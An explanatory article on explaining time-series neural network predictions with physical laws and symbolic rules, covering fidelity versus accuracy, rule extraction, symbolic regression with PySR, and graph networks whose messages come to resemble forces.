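# Explaining time-series predictions with physical laws and symbolic rules

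## Laws, rules and the three things they can explain

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as the hourly height of a tide, the yearly number of sunspots, or the voltage across a patient's chest during a heartbeat. Neural networks can learn to forecast how a series will continue or to sort series into classes, often accurately. But a trained network consists of many numerical parameters, which nobody can read like a formula. One way to explain its predictions is to state a law or rule that they appear to follow, such as an equation of motion, a logical condition, or a small machine that moves between named states. Physics offers many candidate laws. However, a law can match a network's forecasts merely because the forecasts are accurate and the world obeys the law.

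### Series, forecasts and trained networks

A time series is a sequence of readings x(0), x(1), ..., x(n), where x(n) is the latest. One-step forecasting predicts x(n+1), and many-step forecasting predicts a longer stretch. A forecaster can predict the whole stretch at once, or it can treat each prediction as a reading when making the next one, which carries early errors into later steps. Classification assigns a series to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for a heartbeat. *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes all these tasks as a network estimating the probability of an output Y given the readings so far, where Y is a window of values in forecasting and one of K labels in classification.

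The network receives a window of past values, perhaps the last 12 readings or the last 500. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs come close to the known answers, and then the parameters stay fixed. The trained network, or model, is an ordinary mathematical function from windows to outputs. The process is whatever generates the series, such as a pendulum, a heart or a computer simulation. A law that holds for the process need not describe anything that happens in the model.

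### Laws, states and symbolic rules

In this subject, a law is an equation or constraint from science that the process obeys. Many laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change. The harmonic oscillator, which describes a weight on a spring or a pendulum with a small swing, obeys x″ = −ω²x. Here x is the displacement from rest, x″ is the acceleration and ω sets how fast the system oscillates. The acceleration always points back towards the rest position and is proportional to the distance from it, so every solution is a sine wave.

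Other laws specify a conserved quantity, which stays constant as the system changes. For the oscillator, this is the energy, which is ½v² + ½ω²x² per unit of mass, where v is the velocity.

The state is the set of quantities that are enough, under the law, to determine what happens next. For the oscillator, these are position and velocity. Position alone is not enough because a pendulum at half its maximum displacement could be moving outward or back. Two successive position readings also work, since their difference shows the direction of travel.

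The term "symbolic rule" is broader and covers any explicit statement that someone offers as an explanation. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, give toy examples from medicine: an if-then condition (a smoker over 60 is at high risk), a path through a decision tree (cholesterol above 240, then blood pressure above 140), and a short program that adds two points for fever and one for a cough. A law can serve as a symbolic rule, but many symbolic rules, such as "tomorrow will be like today", have no standing in science.

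### What maps of important time steps leave out

Existing methods for explaining time-series models instead point mainly to single readings or short subsequences, as Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) observe in *C-SHAP for time series*. They typically produce a saliency map, which scores each time step by how much it mattered to the output.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, imagine a map that marks sample 137 of an electrocardiogram (ECG) as important. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and a cardiologist checking it for left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, looks mainly at the voltage of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each beat. The map may mark the right place without expressing that pattern or its meaning. In one real beat plotted in the paper, two samples have the same height but lie in different parts of the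 beat, and a sample-by-sample view cannot distinguish them.

Many maps also depend on filler data that the reader never sees. To test how much a stretch of the signal matters, the method removes it and measures how the output changes. An ECG has no "off" state, so the method has to fill the gap, perhaps with a flat line or noise. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that the filler frequently dominates the explanation. In their ECG tests, the same explanations scored 0.83 for faithfulness when the test filled the gaps with plausible generated heartbeat, and 0.37 when it used a neutral filler.

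The GRAIL method attributes each prediction to named regions, such as the QRS complex, instead of single samples. Doctors will find this easier to use, but it is still a list of contributions to one prediction. By contrast, a rule such as "a QRS voltage above this threshold means hypertrophy" specifies an output for heartbeats that nobody has tried yet. The rule can therefore turn out to be false, which is a large part of its appeal.

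The other part is vocabulary, since De Felice and colleagues note that clinicians reason about the "onset of tachycardia" (a racing heart) and may struggle with "timestep 47". They distinguish structural opacity, where nobody can follow the computation, from semantic opacity, where the steps don't correspond to anything an expert would recognise. A network can be semantically opaque even when its computation is easy to follow. Physicists want laws for a different reason. According to Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, they would still ask why even if an oracle gave them perfect predictions.

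Symbolic rules can still be hard to read. Stan and colleagues warn that readability depends on a rule's size, its logical form and the names it uses. A decision tree with four hundred branches, for example, is explicit but too large to help anyone understand the model.

### Rules extracted and rules built in

Extraction starts from a trained model. The investigator runs the model on many inputs, records the outputs, and searches for a short rule that reproduces them. This rule is called a surrogate, meaning a simple, readable predictor fitted to imitate a complex one. Some methods also use the model's internal values.

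Designers can build a rule into a network before or during training. They can put it in the architecture, so that the network cannot produce an output that breaks the rule, or in the training objective, as a penalty that grows with each violation. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 across deep learning, not only on time series. Of these, 79 extract symbolic knowledge, 71 build it in, and 123 are hybrids in which neural and symbolic parts work together.

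The usual worry about a surrogate is that its structure differs from that of the model it imitates. Wetzel and colleagues warn that this difference can make it highly unreliable as an explanation of the original. De Felice and colleagues want designers to build in meaningful variables and mechanisms from the start, because no extraction method can guarantee that the model really uses the pattern the method finds.

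They acknowledge that a constraint in the architecture provides a guarantee but can stop the network from fitting the data, while a penalty leaves more freedom and guarantees less. A built-in equation can also apply to the wrong quantities. In one of their examples, a linear system satisfies known physical constraints but operates on internal quantities unrelated to the engineer's concepts. So building a law into a network does not, by itself, give the network's internal variables their physical meaning.

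### One sine wave, several ways to continue it

If a pendulum's position follows a sine wave of amplitude 1, 12 evenly spaced readings per period are 30° apart. Starting from the rest position, the readings are 0, 0.5, 0.866, 1, 0.866, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and so on. If at least one full swing has passed and the latest two readings are again 0 and 0.5, the correct forecast is 0.866, which a forecaster can reach in quite different ways.

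One is a recurrence, a formula that computes each value from the values just before it:

x(n+1) = 2cos(30°)·x(n) − x(n−1)

Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, derived the general form from a pendulum observed at equal intervals. The form follows from the identity sin(a+θ) + sin(a−θ) = 2cos(θ)·sin(a) and holds for any wave height and any starting point. Since 2cos(30°) is 1.732, the forecast is 1.732 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.866.

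Copying an earlier reading is simpler and involves no trigonometry or notion of motion. The series repeats every 12 steps, so the forecaster predicts a reading by repeating the one from 12 steps earlier, which here is 0.866. This is the seasonal naive method from the University of New Mexico's *The forecasters' toolbox*, which sets each forecast equal to the last value from the same season.

The forecaster can instead fit a curve, assuming that the readings follow A·sin(30°·k + φ), where k counts steps, A is the amplitude and the phase φ sets where in the cycle the count begins. The reading is 0 at k = 0 and 0.5 at k = 1, so A·sin(φ) = 0 and A·sin(30° + φ) = 0.5. These equations give φ = 0 and A = 1, so the next value, at k = 2, is sin(60°) ≈ 0.866.

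All these methods match the law of the harmonic oscillator exactly at every later step. Flipping the sign of the reading six steps back also works, as does averaging the recurrence with the copy. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), a study of how transformers (the type of network behind most language models) handle this oscillator, considers several numerical methods that a network might use. One is a 2×2 matrix that carries position and velocity exactly from one step to the next. In the pendulum example, the matrix gives the next position as cos(30°)·x + sin(30°)·v/ω, or 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866, which is again 0.866. Forecasts of this undisturbed wave alone cannot show which method a model is using.

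### Process, behaviour and mechanism

Somebody who reports that "the recurrence explains the forecasts" may therefore mean any of three things.

The process claim is a claim about the world: the pendulum's readings obey the recurrence. Testing it requires readings but no network. Yule made a claim of this kind about sunspots. He fitted the recurrence, with an added constant, to the yearly numbers from 1749 to 1924 and obtained a coefficient of 1.624 in place of 2cos(θ). This corresponds to a period of 10.08 years, while the usual estimate was a little over 11. Yule suspected that small irregularities in the record had lowered the coefficient and so shortened the apparent period, in which case the rule could have a sensible form but the wrong constant.

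The behaviour claim is that the model's outputs match the recurrence on stated inputs. The investigator tests it by running the model on those inputs and comparing its outputs with the recurrence's. The choice of inputs matters because on some of them accuracy alone guarantees a close match. If the recurrence and the model both stay within 0.01 of the readings, they must stay within 0.02 of each other, however the model works internally. Where a law describes the process well, every accurate model will therefore appear to follow it.

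The mechanism claim is that the model internally uses the recurrence to compute its outputs, multiplying the latest reading by 1.732 and subtracting the previous reading.

A disturbance helps to distinguish these claims. Yule's paper contrasts errors of observation, which do not affect the pendulum's motion, with the disturbance caused when boys get into the room and pelt the pendulum with peas. Suppose a single pea strikes just as the pendulum passes its rest position and doubles its speed. The readings from that moment are 0, 1 and 1.732. A model whose window ends with the 0 and the 1 has to predict the 1.732.

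| Method | Forecast, steady swing | Forecast, after the pea |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 0.866 | 1.732 |
| Copy from 12 steps back | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Sine fitted to the last 12 readings | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| Sine fitted to the last 2 readings | 0.866 | 1.732 |

Copying fails because it uses only readings from the old swing. The 12-reading least-squares fit, with the period held fixed, does little better, since eleven of its readings come from the old swing. A model that outputs 1.732 here has passed a test that a model that only copies would fail, and the behaviour claim now covers a wider set of inputs.

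The mechanism claim is still open, though. With the period fixed, only one sine wave passes through two given readings, and the recurrence always gives its next value. The recurrence and the two-reading fit are therefore the same function, so no input can distinguish them. They differ only in their intermediate steps, where the fit computes an amplitude and a phase that the recurrence doesn't need.

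How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish interpreting an algorithm from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and argue that a surrogate can teach scientists something real even when it is wrong about the network. A physicist looking for a new equation may need only a process claim. Someone who has to trust the model on pendulums unlike any in its training data needs a behaviour claim that covers those pendulums, or a mechanism claim that gives a reason to expect the same behaviour on them.

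### The order of the work

An investigator first writes down which of the three things the rule is meant to explain, for which model and on which inputs. The next step is to decide how to score a rule against the data and, separately, against the model, because a search for a rule needs a score to guide it. The investigator then extracts the rule from the trained model or builds it in before training.

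If the rule scores well on ordinary inputs, the investigator changes the inputs in ways with known physical consequences, as with the pea. Rival rules should face the same tests, especially copying, since many real series repeat themselves. Retraining the model on a new task that requires the same law, such as predicting the force on a planet after predicting its path, can also show whether anything it learned carries over. The last step is to read the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and alter them to see whether the output changes as the rule predicts. This is laborious, but only evidence from inside the network could distinguish the recurrence from the two-reading fit.

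## Scoring a rule against the data and against the model

Suppose we have a trained forecasting model, a candidate rule and N test windows. For window i, let yᵢ be the reading that came next, fᵢ the model's forecast and gᵢ the rule's forecast. Three root-mean-square (RMS) distances measure how far apart these values are.

| Quantity | Formula | A small value means |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the rule | E(g, y) = √(mean of (gᵢ − yᵢ)²) | the rule is accurate |
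| Error of the model | E(f, y) = √(mean of (fᵢ − yᵢ)²) | the model is accurate |
| Gap between rule and model | E(g, f) = √(mean of (gᵢ − fᵢ)²) | the rule has high fidelity |

In classification, a rule's accuracy is the share of test series it puts in the correct class, and its fidelity is the share it puts in the same class as the model does. Accuracy is evidence about whether the rule describes the process behind the data, and fidelity is evidence about whether it describes the model's behaviour. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given values, can minimise either the formula's error against the data, E(g, y), or its error against the model's predictions, E(g, f). This choice determines whether the formula describes the process or the model.

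### Replacing a network or explaining it

Researchers began extracting if-then rules from small networks in the late 1980s. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed a classification scheme for these methods that included four measures of a rule's quality. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, lists the measures as fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility (the number of rules and of conditions in each) and consistency (whether rules extracted after different training runs classify test examples alike).

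Early work tended to pursue fidelity and accuracy together. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a trained network, and reported trees that did well on both. Zhou pointed out that the two can conflict. When a network misclassifies an example, a rule can't match both the network's output (fidelity) and the correct label (accuracy). Zhou had encountered this problem with an extraction method that produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another.

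Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. In rule extraction "using" neural networks, the network is only a tool for finding a readable, accurate predictor, so the rule's fidelity to the network doesn't matter. Rule extraction "for" neural networks is meant to explain the network, so the rule should reproduce the network's mistakes, even if correcting them would make it more accurate. *NN2Rules* (2022) fully meets the second goal by converting a network into a list of rules that always agrees with it, so the full list has exactly the network's accuracy on test data.

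Rules that explain models of physical systems should be scored on accuracy as well as fidelity, because a fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the rule and the model are. Zhou, by contrast, would leave accuracy out of the scoring when the aim is to explain the network. High fidelity also doesn't show how a network works, which is what Zhou wanted it for. For instance, the recurrence has perfect fidelity to a model that uses the two-reading sine fit, even though the two calculate their predictions differently.

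Fidelity also depends on how much a rule covers. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, therefore also lists completeness, the share of inputs to which the rules apply. A rule that applies to 5% of heartbeats can match the model on all of them and leave the other 95% unexplained. A related problem is that a vague rule, such as "The next reading will be higher", is compatible with many different forecasts. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules exhaustive only if it allows at most one output for each input.

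In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) drew a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. The calculation needs the model's average output when only some features are known, and there are two ways to fill in the others. The observational way uses values that normally accompany the known ones, and the interventional way ignores that relationship. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional Shapley value for BMI was zero, but the observational one was not, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

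Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to. In a test on real loan data, changing the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that the observational values ranked highest. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs to know about the underlying biological process. When Chen and colleagues simulated a response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. Neighbouring readings in a time series are often strongly correlated, so an explanation that is true to the data can easily assign importance to a reading that the model doesn't use.

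### Why accurate rules agree with accurate models

The difference between rule and model, gᵢ − fᵢ, is the rule's error minus the model's error. RMS distances obey the triangle inequality, just as distances on a map do: going straight from g to f is never longer than going by way of y. Therefore

E(g, f) ≤ E(g, y) + E(f, y)

If a rule and a model are each within 0.01 of the data, as with the recurrence earlier, they differ from each other by at most 0.02. Likewise, a rule and a classifier that are each right on 95% of series must agree on at least 90%. The central difficulty in explaining forecasts with known physics is therefore that a law already known to be accurate will score high fidelity to any accurate model on ordinary data.

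Squaring the difference and averaging gives the exact gap:

E(g, f)² = E(g, y)² + E(f, y)² − 2 × mean of (gᵢ − yᵢ)(fᵢ − yᵢ)

The last term depends on how the two sets of errors are correlated. With errors of 0.01 each, the gap is 0.02 if the errors are exact opposites, about 0.014 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are identical. Any equally accurate rule whose errors are uncorrelated with the model's would also have a gap of about 0.014, so that result is less impressive than it may look on a wave of height 1.

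Current definitions have this difficulty too. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) formally define a faithful explanation as one from which the model's output can be predicted. On ordinary data, an accurate law passes that test for every accurate model. But they also note that a model may encode information it doesn't use, and they want explanations to capture how changes in the input alter the output. They found that many existing explanation methods are sensitive to shifts in the kind of data.

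### A pendulum that never swings wide

The equation x″ = −ω²x only approximates the motion of a pendulum. A frictionless pendulum obeys θ″ = −ω² sin θ, where θ is the angle in radians from hanging straight down. The linear rule θ″ = −ω²θ replaces sin θ with θ, which makes little difference when the angle is small.

| θ (radians) | θ (degrees) | sin θ | Excess of θ over sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0998 | 0.17% |
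| 0.2 | 11.5 | 0.1987 | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 0.4794 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 57.3 | 0.8415 | 19% |
| 2 | 114.6 | 0.9093 | 120% |

Suppose a network trained only on swings below 0.2 radians learns the linear rule for predicting acceleration from angle. An investigator who compares its outputs with the true law on these swings finds a discrepancy of at most 0.67%, and could easily conclude that the network has learned the true law. Testing more small swings won't reveal the mistake. At 2 radians, where a rigid rod must hold the weight above the pivot, the true acceleration is 0.909ω², but the network outputs 2ω².

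A small discrepancy can grow over a long forecast. For a swing of 0.2 radians, the true period is 0.25% longer than the linear rule's 2π/ω, so after 100 swings the rule's forecast is off by a quarter of a period. Lowering ω slightly in the linear rule removes this drift for one swing size, but not for all sizes at once.

### Inputs on which the rules disagree

An investigator can calculate where two rules disagree before running the model. With ω = 1, the true and linear accelerations differ by θ − sin θ, which is roughly θ³/6. If the model's typical error is 0.01, a difference three times that size requires an angle of about 0.57 radians. Individual outputs at much smaller angles can't distinguish the two rules.

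Off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data, can separate the rules, but they don't always. A pendulum of a new length may be unlike any in the training data, yet if it swings through only 0.1 radians, the true law and the linear rule still agree to within 0.17%. If the training data include some wide swings, other wide swings from the same source will also separate the rules.

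A network trained only on small swings might match neither rule on large ones, because its training did not constrain its outputs there. The investigator would then have to restrict the behaviour claim to small swings, where both rules describe the outputs about equally well.

### Matching the model's errors

Zhou's conflict between accuracy and fidelity suggests another test, which is to compare the rule with the model on inputs where the model is wrong. Any correct rule agrees with the model where the model is right, but a rule that also reproduces the model's wrong answers has probably captured something about the model itself.

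Suppose a model sorts 2,000 heartbeats into two classes and gets 100 wrong. Rules A and B also get 100 wrong each. Rule A shares 5 of its errors with the model, which is the average expected by chance, and rule B shares 90. Both rules have high overall fidelity to the model, 90.5% for rule A and 99% for rule B. But on the 100 heartbeats the model got wrong, rule A matches it only 5% of the time, while rule B matches it 90% of the time.

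A rule and a model can share errors for more ordinary reasons. Some heartbeats are mislabeled, or are so ambiguous that almost any classifier would get them wrong. No forecasting method can predict measurement noise, so an accurate rule and an accurate model both miss it by nearly the same amount, which makes their errors look alike. Simulated data avoid this problem because the investigator knows the noise-free values. With real data, the investigator can check whether a rival rule of similar accuracy has a larger gap from the model. This gap, E(g, f), is calculated without the readings, so their noise can't make the rule look closer to the model than its rival.

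For the pendulum, error matching could work even without wide swings. The linear rule overstates the acceleration by about θ³/6, or 0.0013 at 0.2 radians when ω = 1. If the network's deviations from an exact simulation follow that curve, the linear rule will reproduce them, unlike the true law. This is demanding, because the network's other errors would have to be well below 0.0013.

### How far a good score should shift belief

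The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of that result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the hypothesis is that the network follows the true pendulum law up to 2 radians, and the rival is that it follows the linear rule. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

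An investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a network has learned the true law. The network would pass a small-swing test with probability 0.95 whether or not it has learned the law, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.95 = 1. The probability therefore stays at 20%, and ten more such tests would not change it.

Now the investigator requires the network's outputs to be within 5% of the true law at every angle up to 2 radians. A network that has learned the true law passes with probability 0.8, because training is imperfect, and one that has learned the linear rule passes with probability 0.01. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 and raises the odds that the network has learned the true law to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.99 and lowers that probability to about 5%.

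The calculation covers only the rivals that somebody has thought of. A network that computed θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120 would also pass, since it is only 2.6% too high at 2 radians. At 3 radians it would output 0.525, where the true law gives 0.141. Some rivals, like the recurrence and the two-reading fit, are the same function, so the ratio is 1 for every input. Evidence to distinguish them has to come from interventions that alter the network's internal activations.

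### Scoring explanations of working forecasters

Sales and electricity demand rarely have a known law to test, so recent work on explaining forecasts of them mostly evaluates surrogates and lists of influential inputs. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) studied AutoGluon, which combines many forecasting models, on 70 series of daily sales from Walmart stores. They trained a surrogate made of decision trees to imitate its forecasts, then computed Shapley values for the surrogate.

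To check these values, Zhao and Ma injected an effect of known size into the data. In their example, raising a price from $10 to $11 cuts demand by 10 units, so a day's sales fall from 102 to 92. They retrained the surrogate on the altered data and found a correlation of 0.961 between the contribution it assigned to price and the injected effect.

This procedure tests the surrogate and its Shapley values well, but it tests the surrogate's link to AutoGluon only weakly. Because the surrogate is retrained, a high correlation shows that it can learn an effect from its new training data, not that the original surrogate had found the effects AutoGluon relies on. Correlation also ignores scale, so contributions half the true size could still score 1. Zhao and Ma caution that they tested one feature's direct effect and no interactions between features. They also gave the surrogate few past readings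 to keep the explanations readable, so its structure is a poor guide to AutoGluon's.

Zhao and Ma show the surrogate's fidelity in plots but give no overall figure. Fidelity and AutoGluon's accuracy were both higher on series with regular patterns, and they suggest using regularity as a measure of confidence in an explanation. This calls for caution because, by the triangle inequality, two forecasters that are both accurate on a regular series can't differ much from each other. High fidelity is therefore easier to achieve on such series and is weaker evidence for the explanation.

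Simpler surrogates can lose a good deal of information about which inputs influence a model. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, explained MOMENT, a time-series foundation model (one pretrained on many series and applied to new ones), by ranking past readings by their influence. Their test replaces the top-ranked readings with an average value. A forecast step passes if this changes the forecast enough, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked readings does. Rankings based on changes in the model's internal representation passed at 88.9% of steps on exchange-rate data and 96.3% on weather data. After they added sparse linear surrogates, the rates fell to 59.9% and 72.1%. They attribute the drop to strongly nonlinear behaviour that a linear formula approximates badly. These are preliminary results on one model, and the test evaluates the ranking of inputs without measuring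 E(g, f).

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "fidelity" in yet another sense. Its forecaster, IB-Forecast, combines a learned seasonal profile with a few stretches of the recent past, which a built-in mask selects. Comprehensiveness measures how far deleting the selected stretches moves the forecast, and sufficiency measures how far keeping only those stretches moves it. Both are relative to the effect of deleting everything. The fidelity score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so an ideal selection scores about 1.

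Zheng and colleagues made three corrections to compare methods fairly. They limited every method to the number of inputs that IB-Forecast's mask selected, held the window's original mean and spread fixed, and filled each gap with the model's own reference value, such as the usual level for that hour. IB-Forecast scored 0.950 and 0.923 on two sets of readings from electricity transformers and 0.848 on weather data, with masks that selected roughly 14% to 20% of the input. The best method applied after training scored 0.820 on the first transformer set.

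The design accounts for part of this success. IB-Forecast treats an unselected stretch as if it followed the seasonal profile, and the evaluation fills deleted stretches with the same profile. The heartbeat tests by Menadjiev and colleagues showed that the choice of filler can matter a great deal. The figure of 14% to 20% also leaves out the mean and spread, which the model computes from the whole window. The network that chooses the stretches reads the whole window too.

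The score also rewards concentration. A mask that selected the entire input scored a perfect 1.0, which Zheng and colleagues call vacuous because such a mask excludes nothing. The weights of DLinear, a linear forecaster, give the exact contribution of every past reading. These contributions scored only between 0.39 and 0.84, because DLinear relies on readings spread across the window and the test allows only a small selection.

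## Extracting an equation from a trained network

Extracting a formula from a trained network requires choosing which values to fit and how to search for a formula that fits them. The search works the same way whether the values come from a telescope, the network's forecasts or one of its middle layers, but the formula explains something different in each case.

### How the search works

Symbolic regression starts from examples, each with some inputs and a target value. The investigator chooses the variables that a formula may contain and the operators that it may apply to them, such as +, ×, ÷ and sine. These choices can affect how hard the formula is to find. For example, a force law is much easier to find if the variables include the distance r between two bodies than if they include only the bodies' coordinates.

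The program stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The formula's complexity is the number of these parts. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) gives the example of 3x + a, which has a complexity of five because it contains 3, x, a and two operators. Users can make some operators, such as sine, count for more than others.

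With ten symbols there are 10¹⁶ strings of length 16, so no program can try them all. PySR, an open-source program, imitates natural selection instead. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) summarises the steps. PySR begins with several separate populations of formulas. It draws a few formulas from one population, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines accuracy and simplicity. It usually copies the fitter one, then either mutates the copy by changing, adding or removing a node in its tree, or swaps part of that tree with part of another formula's. A mutation that lowers fitness may be rejected. After each round, PySR simplifies some formulas, for example turning x + x + x into 3x, and tunes their constants to reduce the error. Formulas occasionally migrate between populations.

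Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. This list is the Pareto front. Error falls as the formulas on it get longer, so accuracy alone would always favour the longest. PySR therefore picks the formula with the highest score:

score = −(change in ln(error)) / (change in complexity)

The score compares each formula's length and error with those of the next simpler formula on the front, so it is high where a small increase in length greatly reduces the error.

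*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used the same rule with an older program, Eureqa. The table shows part of a front from a network trained on particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles, and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. The correct answer is some combination of m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r². The scores in the table are calculated from the published errors.

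| Formula | Complexity | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx/r² | 8 | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The rule selects the formula of complexity 16, which has the correct form. But it can also select an incomplete formula. On the paper's front for an inverse-square force, −142m₂Δy/r³ has the top score, 0.44, even though it leaves out the horizontal separation. A longer formula that includes the separation scores 0.42, although its error is about a ninth as large. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, therefore recommend treating the front as a short list of candidates for further experiments.

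### Choosing the values to fit

Fitting an equation directly to raw measurements needs no network, but it supports only a process claim and quickly becomes impractical. Cranmer and colleagues imagine a quantity that depends on 100 time steps through two unknown functions, with g applied to each step and f applied to the sum of the results. If each function requires a search through 10⁹ candidates, finding both at once means searching 10¹⁸ combinations. A network that learns f and g as separate components lets the investigator fit them one at a time, which means searching only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on the data for every particle in a simulated six-body system, it returned a poorly fitting formula that they call meaningless.

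The choice of coordinates also matters. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), the program AI Feynman recovered the equation of Mars's orbit from astronomical observations once the researchers built in ways to change the frame of reference and reduce three dimensions to two. Kepler took both steps before he found the ellipse.

Fitting an equation to the network's outputs instead minimises E(g, f) and supports a claim about the network's behaviour. The quark-gluon study used this approach to search for a formula in known physical quantities that approximates the output of a classifier, which identifies the type of particle that produced a spray of debris in a collider. Tan and colleagues note that when researchers applied the approach to a transformer trained on planetary orbits, the search returned different force laws for different samples.

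A formula found with the help of a network doesn't necessarily explain that network. *Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) uses a network only as a filter, to turn noisy data into a smooth function. A separate stage then searches for the equation, which isn't meant to explain how the network works.

The investigator can also fit a formula to a single component inside the network. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish functional interpretation, which describes a whole function from input to output, from mechanistic interpretation, which follows the individual operations. A formula for one component is a functional interpretation of that component, but it also supports a partial mechanistic claim about the network, namely that the network computes a quantity that follows this formula on the way to its forecast. The formula does not show how the component's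 own layers produce that quantity.

### Messages that could be forces

Cranmer and colleagues established this approach in a 2020 paper. They simulated four or eight particles moving under a known force, such as gravity, springs or electric charge, and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration at a given instant.

For each pair of particles, a graph network uses a small network called the edge model, which takes the properties of both particles and outputs a list of numbers called the message. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle. A second small network, the node model, takes this sum and the particle's own properties and outputs the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces between pairs add up to a net force, which is divided by the particle's mass to give its acceleration. But the basic design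 doesn't require the messages to be forces. Each message can contain 100 numbers, and both models can learn almost any function.

An earlier paper, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, sketches why the messages might become forces anyway. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and leave mass aside. With one neighbour, the node model g must turn the message m₁ into the force f₁, so g(m₁) = f₁. With two neighbours, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces:

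g(m₁ + m₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(m₁) + g(m₂)

So g must be linear for a given receiving particle. If a message has the same number of components as the force, and g is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy. This is why the formulas in the table mix Δx and Δy.

The argument assumes perfect predictions for any number of particles, and it doesn't hold for wide messages. If a message can carry 100 numbers, the edge model could pass on each neighbour's properties and the node model could compute the forces. The 2019 paper calls this cheating and tests for it by adding particles. Among networks trained on four or six bodies, those whose messages had more components than the force had rapidly growing errors on larger systems, while those with narrow messages generalised better.

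### Similar errors, different messages

The 2020 paper compares four ways of training the network:

- The standard version has 100 message components and no restriction on them.
- The bottleneck version has only as many components as the force, two or three.
- The L1 version has 100 components but adds a penalty proportional to their absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero.
- The KL version makes each component a random draw with a learned mean and spread, and penalises it for departing from a standard bell curve.

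To test whether the messages represented forces, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message components that varied most and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. R² is the share of a component's variation that this fit explains, so it is 1 if the message is an exact linear transformation of the force and 0 if the two are linearly unrelated. The results below are for two-dimensional simulations, and the error is for predicted acceleration on test data.

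| Version | R², 1/r² force | Error | R², 1/r force | Error | R², charges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.004 | 1.6 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.016 | 49 |
| Bottleneck | 0.993 | 1.6 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.947 | 50 |
| L1 | 0.990 | 1.2 | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.004 | 52 |
| KL | 0.770 | 9.3 | 0.796 | 3.5 | 0.185 | 60 |

A network's prediction error does not reliably show whether its messages represent forces. On the inverse-square force, the standard and bottleneck networks have the same error, but the force accounts for almost none of the variation in the standard network's messages and almost all of it in the bottleneck network's. On the 1/r force, the KL network's error is 45 times the standard network's, but its messages resemble forces far more closely. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network has the lowest error of the four, but the force accounts for almost none of the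 variation in its messages (R² = 0.002).

However, a low R² doesn't prove that the force is absent from the message. The fit predicts the message from the force, so R² measures how much of the message's variation the force explains. A message that contained the force and a lot of other information could still have an R² close to 0. The standard networks lack a component that an investigator could read as a force.

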